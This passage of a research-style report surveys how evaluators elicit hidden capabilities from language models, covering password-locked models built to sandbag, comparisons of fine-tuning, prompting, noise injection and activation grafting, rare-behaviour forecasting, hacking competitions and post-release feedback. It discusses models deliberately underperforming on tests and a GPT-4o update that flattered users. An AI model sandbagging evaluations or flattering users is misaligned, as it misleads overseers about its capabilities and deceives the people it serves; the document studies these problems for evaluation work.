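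The effect also carried over to other locked skills. Training a model on 512 demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics restored as much performance in the others as training on demonstrations that covered them all. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill usually unlocked the other. This happened even when each skill had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the carry-over varied by subject.

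Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's score but often left them far below their score with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Training on reference explanations also never fully restored the locked models' skill at explaining mistakes in code, probably because the explanations they could write with the password were better than the references.

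### Prompting, noise and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare elicitation methods. It added a harder "circuit-broken" model, which had been further trained to scramble its internal activity whenever the password was missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity, failed. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

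Taylor and colleagues tested the methods under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks, and a second team had to identify those two. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the study is still informative about elicitation.

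The auditors had time to train four of the five models, each time on one correct answer from Claude Opus, for many passes. Wherever they tried this on the model that underperformed broadly, its score rose above what the password produced. They did not get to train the other underperforming model on hacking exercises, the only tasks where its score was too low. The researchers did so afterwards, and its score rose by 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the recovery rate was about 270%. A rate so far above 100% means the training did more than remove the lock. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which inflates every gain a little.

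Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at showing which models had been deliberately underperforming, because it also improved honest models. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on the tested task as a routine precaution.

Their other methods did worse. Sixteen system prompts and a few solved examples raised some honest models' scores more than they raised one underperforming model's. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the lost performance. *Noise injection* adds small random numbers to a model's parameters, in the hope that this will disrupt the underperformance before it damages the capability. The models' best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where they underperformed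 and 1.04 times on tasks where they did not.

Two papers from 2026 allow a broader comparison. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used the models that the *Elicitation Game* team had released, two of each kind.

| Models | Prompting | Noise injection | Supervised fine-tuning |
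|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models (Le and colleagues), recovery rate | Not compared | 0–3% | 90–103% |
| Two underperforming models (Taylor and colleagues), recovery | Unreliable | Small and inconsistent | More than 100% on the tasks tried |
| Two released password-locked models (Niyigaba and colleagues), accuracy | 50–58% | 16% | 18–39% |
| Two released circuit-broken models (Niyigaba and colleagues), accuracy | 25–61% | About 0% | 29–58% |

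The third row conflicts with the first two, since prompting beat fine-tuning on the released password-locked models. The amount and type of training data may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU and used only 4 to 16 in some comparisons, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points on one of the released models.

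Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four ordinary models that had been told to answer wrongly. On MMLU, full fine-tuning raised Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24% to 68%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered it to 16%. Solved examples worked best for Qwen3-32B, raising its accuracy from 27% to 73%, compared with 64% for fine-tuning. A tester who used only one of these methods would have underestimated one of the models. Fine-tuning has the best overall record, but testers should also try prompting, which takes little compute, and use the highest score.

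### Editing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues also revisited the finding that steering fails. Their method, reference-grafting, compares a model's internal activity when it is doing its best with its activity when it is underperforming. The average difference gives a direction *v*. If *h* is the list of numbers that describes the activity at some layer, the method replaces it with

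*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*,

where *t* is the typical position along *v* when the model is doing its best. Ordinary steering pushes the activity some distance along *v*, whereas grafting sets it to the position that goes with good performance. The distinction matters because the lock behaved like a switch. In the model that Le and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60% of the way to the unlocked value, then rose sharply.

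Grafting recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on all eleven models, about the same as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction from primary-school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, so testers may not need demonstrations of the dangerous task. However, they need some cases in which the model is known to be doing its best. Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% when they didn't use the password to get such cases. A direction from models that followed an instruction to underperform recovered nothing from models with a trained lock.

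Circuit-broken models remained a problem. Neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% on the ones that Le and colleagues built themselves. On a released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the letter the model chose. But much of the text it wrote was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the figure to 35%. Testers who use multiple-choice questions to check an elicitation method should also read the model's free-form answers.

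### Whether built models are too easy to unlock

The main objection to this research, which Greenblatt and colleagues raise themselves, is that a model built to hide a skill may differ from one that underperforms for its own reasons. Their locks follow a simple rule, while a real model's behaviour may depend on its situation in much more complicated ways. They also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to elicit. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own reasons might adapt to attempts to elicit its skills.

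Training can also restore a model's performance by making it worse at following system prompts in general, which has little to do with hidden skills. The LessWrong post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* describes models whose system prompt told them to underperform, and training restored their performance only for this reason. Training would not restore performance this way in a model that underperformed without such an instruction.

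Some results partly answer this objection. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, rather than adding it as a thin layer to a finished model. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but it worked. The type of trigger made little difference. For example, when a mathematics model did well in English and badly in Spanish, a few good Spanish answers were enough to restore its performance.

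Le and colleagues departed further from the original design by using reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers whenever a prompt looked like a test. They used no password and changed the wording of the test cues between training and evaluation. Grafting recovered 95–101% of the lost performance in three model families. But when the models wrote free-form answers during this training, grafting failed to restore fluent performance in three of four runs. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored performance that reinforcement learning had failed to elicit.

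All these models are artificial, so a method that unlocks every one of them might still fail on a model that underperforms without having been made to. A method's failures on these models are more informative than its successes, because if it can't recover a skill that researchers know is there, its failure on an ordinary model is very weak evidence about what that model can do. So a failure of noise injection or refusal training is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability, while a failure of fine-tuning with good demonstrations deserves some weight.

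Greenblatt and colleagues also think their results are more informative about deliberate underperformance than about cases where elicitation fails for other reasons. A model that has never practised a skill in a usable form may need far more than a few demonstrations, even if it has most of the relevant knowledge.

### When nobody can supply good demonstrations

The most worrying capabilities may be those in which a model is better than anyone who could demonstrate them. They may also involve tasks with no agreed correct answer, such as open-ended research. Demonstrations from another model are not always a good substitute for human ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that they could disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think.

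If testers can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the model that the locked model imitated was so weak that the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. Fine-tuning the locked model on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, as long as the researchers stopped the fine-tuning early.

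If testers can't judge the answers, they can train the model on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the effect carries over. The evidence is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues saw strong carry-over, but they had locked both the training tasks and the test tasks. In the UK study, the model that underperformed on many tasks gained 17 points on hacking exercises after one demonstration of a science question. The model that underperformed only on hacking did not improve at hacking after training on other tasks, because it already did those other tasks normally and the training had no underperformance to correct.

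Another option is to do without human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The pretrained models it tested had no incentive to underperform, so the results don't show that the method would work on a model that does so deliberately.

### What access each method needs

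| Method | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Ordinary text access | A few correct answers |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | An interface that allows it | Nothing more |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service or the parameters | From one to a few hundred good demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | A fine-tuning service for simple versions, otherwise the parameters | A reliable way to score answers, and some early successes |
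| Noise injection | The parameters | Many repeated runs |
| Reference-grafting | The parameters and internal activity | A few cases in which the model does its best |

Developers can use every method in the table. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that prompting a helpful-only version is convenient because developers can use the same model for many tests, whereas fine-tuning usually requires training a separate version for each dangerous capability.

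An outside evaluator of a closed model often has only the first two methods, and sometimes a public fine-tuning service. The evaluator can use such a service for more than supervised training, by collecting the model's answers, scoring them, uploading the best as training data and repeating. Greenblatt and colleagues used this procedure. But the provider controls the training settings and may reject training data on dangerous topics.

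An evaluator who cannot train the model can ask the developer to do it. The evaluator would supply the demonstrations and keep the test questions secret until training was over. The developer would then return the scores and full transcripts, so that the evaluator could check for incoherent or memorised answers.

The evaluator could also ask for a practice run. The developer would lock a copy of its model on a harmless task and keep the password and the true score to itself. The evaluator would try to recover the skill with the same access it had for the real test. Comparing the two scores would then give the evaluator's recovery rate with those methods on that model. An evaluator that recovered only 30% of the skill in practice could not credibly present a low score on the real test as the model's limit.

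A thorough test with prompts alone may still be a fair guide to what customers could do with the model if they can't fine-tune it and nobody has stolen its parameters. But the UK study suggests that prompting alone is not enough when the model may be deliberately underperforming.

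## Capabilities found by competitors and users

After a model's release, users find capabilities that test teams miss, even though few users set out to test it. An outside evaluator may have a model for only ten days, while millions of users have it for as long as they like and make far more attempts. Some users have skills that the testers lack, such as judging a chess game or a mathematical proof, and users also try tasks that nobody thought to include in a test.

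### The arithmetic of rare successes

If a model succeeds at a task once in every 10,000 attempts, a test team that runs 100 trials has only about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one success. A million attempts by users would produce about 100 successes.

A tester who sees no successes can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

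| Trials, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes that this rate would give in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To show that a task's success rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a success. At $10 each, the average for AISI's hacking runs, those trials would cost $300,000 for a single task.

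The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users will do. A hundred runs of one prompt put a limit on that prompt's success rate, but a differently worded prompt may do much better. Not all of the million uses will be attempts at the task. If one use in 1,000 is an attempt, the chance that any attempt succeeds is only about 10%. Someone also has to notice the success and tell other people.

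### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small sample

The 3/*n* limit depends only on whether each trial succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by also measuring how close each prompt came to succeeding. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

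The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that high.
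4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, suppose that the best prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.01%, and the best in 1,000 has 0.1%. This tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the elicitation probability will be about 0.6% for the best prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the best in 100,000.

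Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high because they would make a developer overconfident.

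Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

A model can be risky even if no single prompt works well. If users send 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

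The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a service that handles a billion requests is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, so it can predict the effect of more prompts of those kinds, but not of new kinds. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real prompts after release, which would help. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a complementary method that estimates the elicitation probabilities themselves by sampling from the model's internal activity. The forecast could use these estimates as inputs.

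### Paying outsiders to try

To find new ways to elicit a model's capabilities before an attacker does, a developer or government can offer an *elicitation bounty*, a prize for outsiders who get the best performance from a model on a task. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, proposed such bounties after running AI tracks at two hacking competitions hosted by the company Hack The Box in March 2025.

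The first competition, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in code-breaking and in working out what a program does. Each challenge could be solved on a competitor's own machine. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days later and had 62 challenges of many kinds. It drew 8,129 teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one.

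| Agent | Who entered it | First competition, solved of 20 (rank) | Second competition, solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security start-up | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | AI developer | 19 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Independent entrant | 19 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | Did not enter |
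| Project S1ngularity | Independent entrant | 14 (65th) | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition so that AI would solve about half the challenges, judging by earlier trials of its own React&Plan agent. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The prize pool was $7,500. (Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19.)

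Extra development time made no visible difference in the first competition. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours on their software. Imperturbable's maker spent 17 hours adapting two existing agents, mostly on prompts that stopped the model from guessing the flag, made it inspect the task before planning, and recommended tools it could use easily. Palisade used the ordinary Claude Code product with a prompt about hacking challenges. All three agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and no agent solved the last one. The competition was too easy to separate the three by challenges solved, so their ranks depended on speed. Anthropic reports that its own entry, which finished 30th with 19 solved, started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house.

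In the second competition, Palisade's software could not connect to outside machines. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges, but one outside team, CAI, solved 32%. Palisade's testers did not lack skill, since their Claude Code agent had tied for the most challenges solved a week earlier. But they had built their software for one kind of challenge, and CAI's result showed how much that limited their score.

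However, only two teams entered AI agents in the second competition: CAI and Palisade itself. If CAI had not entered, the best AI score would have been 5. For the first competition, Palisade had invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, though CAI and three individuals got in touch on their own. Even with a large prize, a bounty that attracts few serious entrants provides little evidence about what a model cannot do.

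Petrov and Volkov present bounties as a cheap way to find overlooked capabilities. Bounties are cheap for the sponsor because entrants do most of the work. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours would have cost $25,000, more than three times the prize pool. Start-ups may accept this for publicity and hobbyists for fun, but a sponsor who needs months of specialist work will probably have to pay for it. Open competitions are also a poor way to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because the winning entries would be useful to an attacker. Such tests would need vetted entrants and secret results.

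### Competitions since then

In November 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. XBOW (2025), a company that sells AI hacking software, points out that OpenAI had earlier found GPT-5 slightly worse than its older o3 model on hacking challenges and unable to complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's report would probably not have expected GPT-5 to rank so high.

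Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared agents with ordinary users. They wrote 17 new challenges for a 24-hour university competition, gave 41 of the participants an AI assistant, and ran four agent frameworks with three Claude models on the same challenges. The best combination of framework and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 to run. The choice of framework made a large difference with a strong model but little with weaker models, which did badly in all four.

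The participants often got less from their assistant because they wrote poor prompts and left out important details. After the competition, they thought less of AI's abilities than before. Some complained of refusals, which did not affect the agents in the same way. Users' opinions of a model can therefore be a poor guide to its capabilities, even after a day of using it. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it entered Claude in a competition for high-school students. Progress was slowest while a researcher pasted the challenges into the chat website, and much faster once Claude could use a standard set of hacking tools.

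Competitions also reveal faults that test designers are unlikely to think of. In a network defence contest, Claude could never log on to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text, which filled the model's context. The software then summarised this text for a fresh copy of the model, but the summary left out the attempt to log on.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a competition that comes closer to measuring what outsiders add. It enters its own bots, which all use essentially the same simple prompt with different models, against bots built by the public. In the second quarter of 2025, its best bot came second of 96, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. That autumn, its best bot came 14th of 134. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded after that round that scaffolds make a much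 larger difference when everyone has access to the best models. In early 2026, Metaculus' best bot came 18th of 173, according to its *FutureEval Spring results*. Outsiders competed for $50,000 in that round, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

Some of the outsiders' lead in 2026 may have come from newer models. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the top ten outsiders who answered its survey used GPT-5.4. Ranking 14th of 134 and ranking 18th of 173 both mean placing in about the top 10%, so nearly all of the relative decline happened during 2025. The results still show how quickly a conclusion about scaffolds can go out of date.

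Comparisons with human teams are becoming harder to interpret because the humans now use AI too. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 corporate competition had AI agents, but nobody can tell whether the agents caused their high rankings. In a November 2025 event that separated teams with AI from teams without it, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. However, the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team finished 32. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes entrants who used agents in a student competition in 2026, some of whom the organisers disqualified. A sponsor who wants to say that a model beat 90% of people now has to check whether those people used AI.

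### Chess in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

The next three discoveries were made without the offer of a prize. Slatton (2023) posted on 18 September that a new OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, could play chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700, lost to it at 2000, and produced no illegal moves.

Slatton had reported that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had given it long instructions, descriptions of the board and prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and it still lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. He now thought the failure was limited to models OpenAI had trained for conversation. The new model continued text, so a user could give it the written record of a game and let it supply the next move.

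Other people could check the claim within days. The researcher Nicholas Carlini connected the model to Lichess, a free chess website, so that anyone could play against it. He lost to it, but one of his colleagues beat it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had argued that ChatGPT, known for making illegal moves, could play at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. Its author later added a note that even this understated what OpenAI's models could do.

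OpenAI gave a likely explanation three months later, in a December 2023 paper quoted by Willison (2024). It disclosed that GPT-4's training data included records of chess games, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure concerns GPT-4, so the source of the other model's skill remains uncertain. Willison also describes later experiments in which other models played much better when they were given three solved examples, or when they had to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next, so part of the difference between the models came from elicitation.

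### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025 and announced that they could reason with images as well as words, for example by cropping a picture or zooming in on it. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that within days, users had found that ChatGPT could often work out where a photograph was taken. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* pointed out the danger to privacy, since a stranger could use the model to find out where someone lives.

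*ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) noted that the ability had "been around for a while" and that o3 might make it popular. OpenAI had already announced the general skill, and users found an alarming application of it.

Later tests were small but more careful. The programmer Simon Willison found that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because the model otherwise used details from his earlier conversations (Willison, 2025, *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*). Two days later, Willison (2025) described a contest between o3 and Sam Patterson, a highly rated player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from pictures. o3 made the better guess in only two of five rounds, but by enough to win narrowly on points. Patterson also put false coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that they did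 not match the scenery. Five rounds are far too few to establish a success rate, but o3's response to the false coordinates is good evidence that it was not simply reading the answer from the file.

### Erdős problems and the GPT-5 models

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. They range from famous conjectures to minor questions that few people have ever looked at. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. This was a feat of literature search. It had begun when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, typed a problem that looked too easy into ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

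Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two people in their early twenties then looked for new solutions. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems. The model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. By 4 January, the pair had a solution to problem 728 that a separate program had checked, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

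In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that a single prompt produced a proof, using a method that specialists had never tried on this type of question. The raw output was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the people who had previously studied the problem had all started in a slightly wrong direction.

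Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and students using public models, not from the companies. But the companies may not have been as far behind as they seemed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google research agent on 700 open problems in early December 2025, before Barreto and Price had their first success (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent had already found that problem 333 was solved, and had produced an apparently new solution to another problem. Google published these results about two months later, after checking them. On 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, showing that AI could solve important open problems.

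### Successes without a count of failures

All three cases became known because they were successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody knows how many problems people tried. It adds that the cost is often unknown, that skilled users may have steered the model, and that the answer may have been in the model's training data.

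With enough users, some impressive results are certain to come from luck. If a model that could only guess named the right town for one photograph in 1,000, a million uploads would produce about 1,000 impressive screenshots. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a proof or a full game of chess, because each requires a long series of correct steps. Selective sharing therefore weakens a user's report as evidence most when the answer is short and a guess could be right. For long answers, it mainly hides how often the model fails.

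Human help and memorised answers are more serious objections, since either could mean the model lacked the capability entirely. They matter least for chess, where the user supplied only the opponent's moves and a game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contains. They matter more for the Erdős problems, where Barreto himself says GPT-5.2's solution to problem 728 closely follows earlier human work. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting it. Tao has also pointed out that a problem may have stayed open for decades only because nobody had seriously tried it (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*).

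Some researchers have since reported the failures too. From Google's 700 problems, an automatic checker picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. People could grade 200 of these, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial or mistaken version of the question. Of the remaining 13, only 5 seemed to be new. The team had earlier counted 9 new solutions but lowered the number as they searched the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of 1 to 2% from a public database of attempts. That rate may be unreliable, because the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, marks a problem as solved when a model claims a solution, whether or not anyone has checked it.

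| Attempts | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, December 2025 (Feng and colleagues) | 700 | 5 apparently new | 0.7% |
| A second Google team, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

These rates do not show steady improvement, because the problems became much harder. Bloom chose the last 68 conjectures as the most difficult and interesting that were still open in August 2026. The models had no internet access or human help, each attempt had a budget of $300, and a program checked every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's solved none. This controlled test removes most objections to the users' reports and confirms that at least one model can solve serious open problems alone, although models still usually fail.

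Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. It solved two of those three in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

The model made only two to five attempts at each of 56 conjectures that it never solved. Three failures on one conjecture are very weak evidence that the model can't solve it. The 3/*n* shortcut does not work for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 63% on the chance of success per attempt. The true chance is probably much lower for most of these conjectures, but the model may solve a few of them with just one more try.

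## Collecting and reading user feedback

GPT-3.5's chess, o3's skill with photographs and the Erdős proofs became known because someone published them. Most users never post about what a model did for them, so a developer has to learn from them in other ways. *Explicit feedback* is what users deliberately submit, such as ratings, written reports and incident forms. *Naturally occurring feedback* is the corrections, complaints, rephrasings and thanks that users write within a conversation. A developer can also study how people use a model, whether or not they express an opinion of it.

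### What the EU Code requires after release

Measure 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor models after release by gathering information about their capabilities, propensities and effects. The purpose is to determine whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether signatories need to update their report to the regulator.

The measure lists eleven example methods. The first four are feedback from end users, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws. The others are public leaderboards and community tests; regular talks with affected groups; monitoring of forums, social media and known malware; work with outside scientists; privacy-preserving analysis of logs; records of rule-breaking; and monitoring of things outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning. Signatories must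 take these examples into account but don't have to use any particular one, and the Code doesn't specify how many reports a developer must read or how soon.

Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning of both where it exists. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The developer doesn't have to give this access if the model is at least as safe as one already judged safe.

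Under Measure 1.2, monitoring results can lead to a broader assessment or a completely new one. A user's report can therefore, in principle, lead to more elicitation of the model.

### What each channel can show

| Channel | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A change in satisfaction across many users, often within days | The reason, and any fault that users like or don't notice |
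| Written reports | A specific fault, often with the prompt and the answer | Users who lack the time, or who don't know that anything went wrong |
| Incident forms | Serious harm and how it happened | Anything that has not yet caused harm |
| Bug bounties | Obscure flaws that take skill to find | Whatever the rules do not pay for |
| Public forums | Surprising successes, failures and new techniques | How often people tried and failed, and what they keep to themselves |
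| Naturally occurring feedback | Problems that users mention in passing but never report | Users who give up, or who leave satisfied without a word |
| Usage analysis | What large numbers of people do with the model | Rare events, and what happens after the conversation |

Ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread because the users who rate answers are not a random sample. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 answers are bad, and that users rate one in 10 bad answers but only one in 100 good ones. The developer receives 1,000 thumbs down and 900 thumbs up, so about 53% of the ratings are negative even though 90% of the answers were good. The share of negative ratings can still show a change from week to week if the buttons and the mix of users stay the same.

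The design of the buttons strongly influences what users submit. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and the shopping site eBay. Eight had no way to give feedback. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some asked for both kinds on the web but only for complaints on a phone, so a company that compared the two groups would see less satisfaction among phone users even if both groups were equally happy.

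The researchers then gave each of 13 eBay users an imagined problem and watched them try to report it with a prototype. Thumbs were the obvious choice for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious or technical, some participants instead looked for a reporting menu or customer support. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs rating applied to the latest answer or to the whole feature, and mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous.

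Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with an optional list of reasons and a text box, plus a separate "Report a problem" link for bugs, harmful content and legal concerns. The study had only 13 participants, all thinking about shopping tools, so it can't show how people would report a dangerous answer from a general chatbot. It does suggest that users may not think of a thumbs down as the way to report serious harm, which is a reason not to be reassured by a low count.

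### How ratings contributed to a fault in GPT-4o

OpenAI has used ratings to train models as well as to monitor them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down ratings to the model's training. The company had often found these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

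OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company relied on for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions. It later called that decision wrong.

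OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so the company was checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault. If users reward agreeable answers, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and testing. To catch such a fault, a developer needs at least one source of evidence that was not used in training, such as expert judgement or a test written to detect it.

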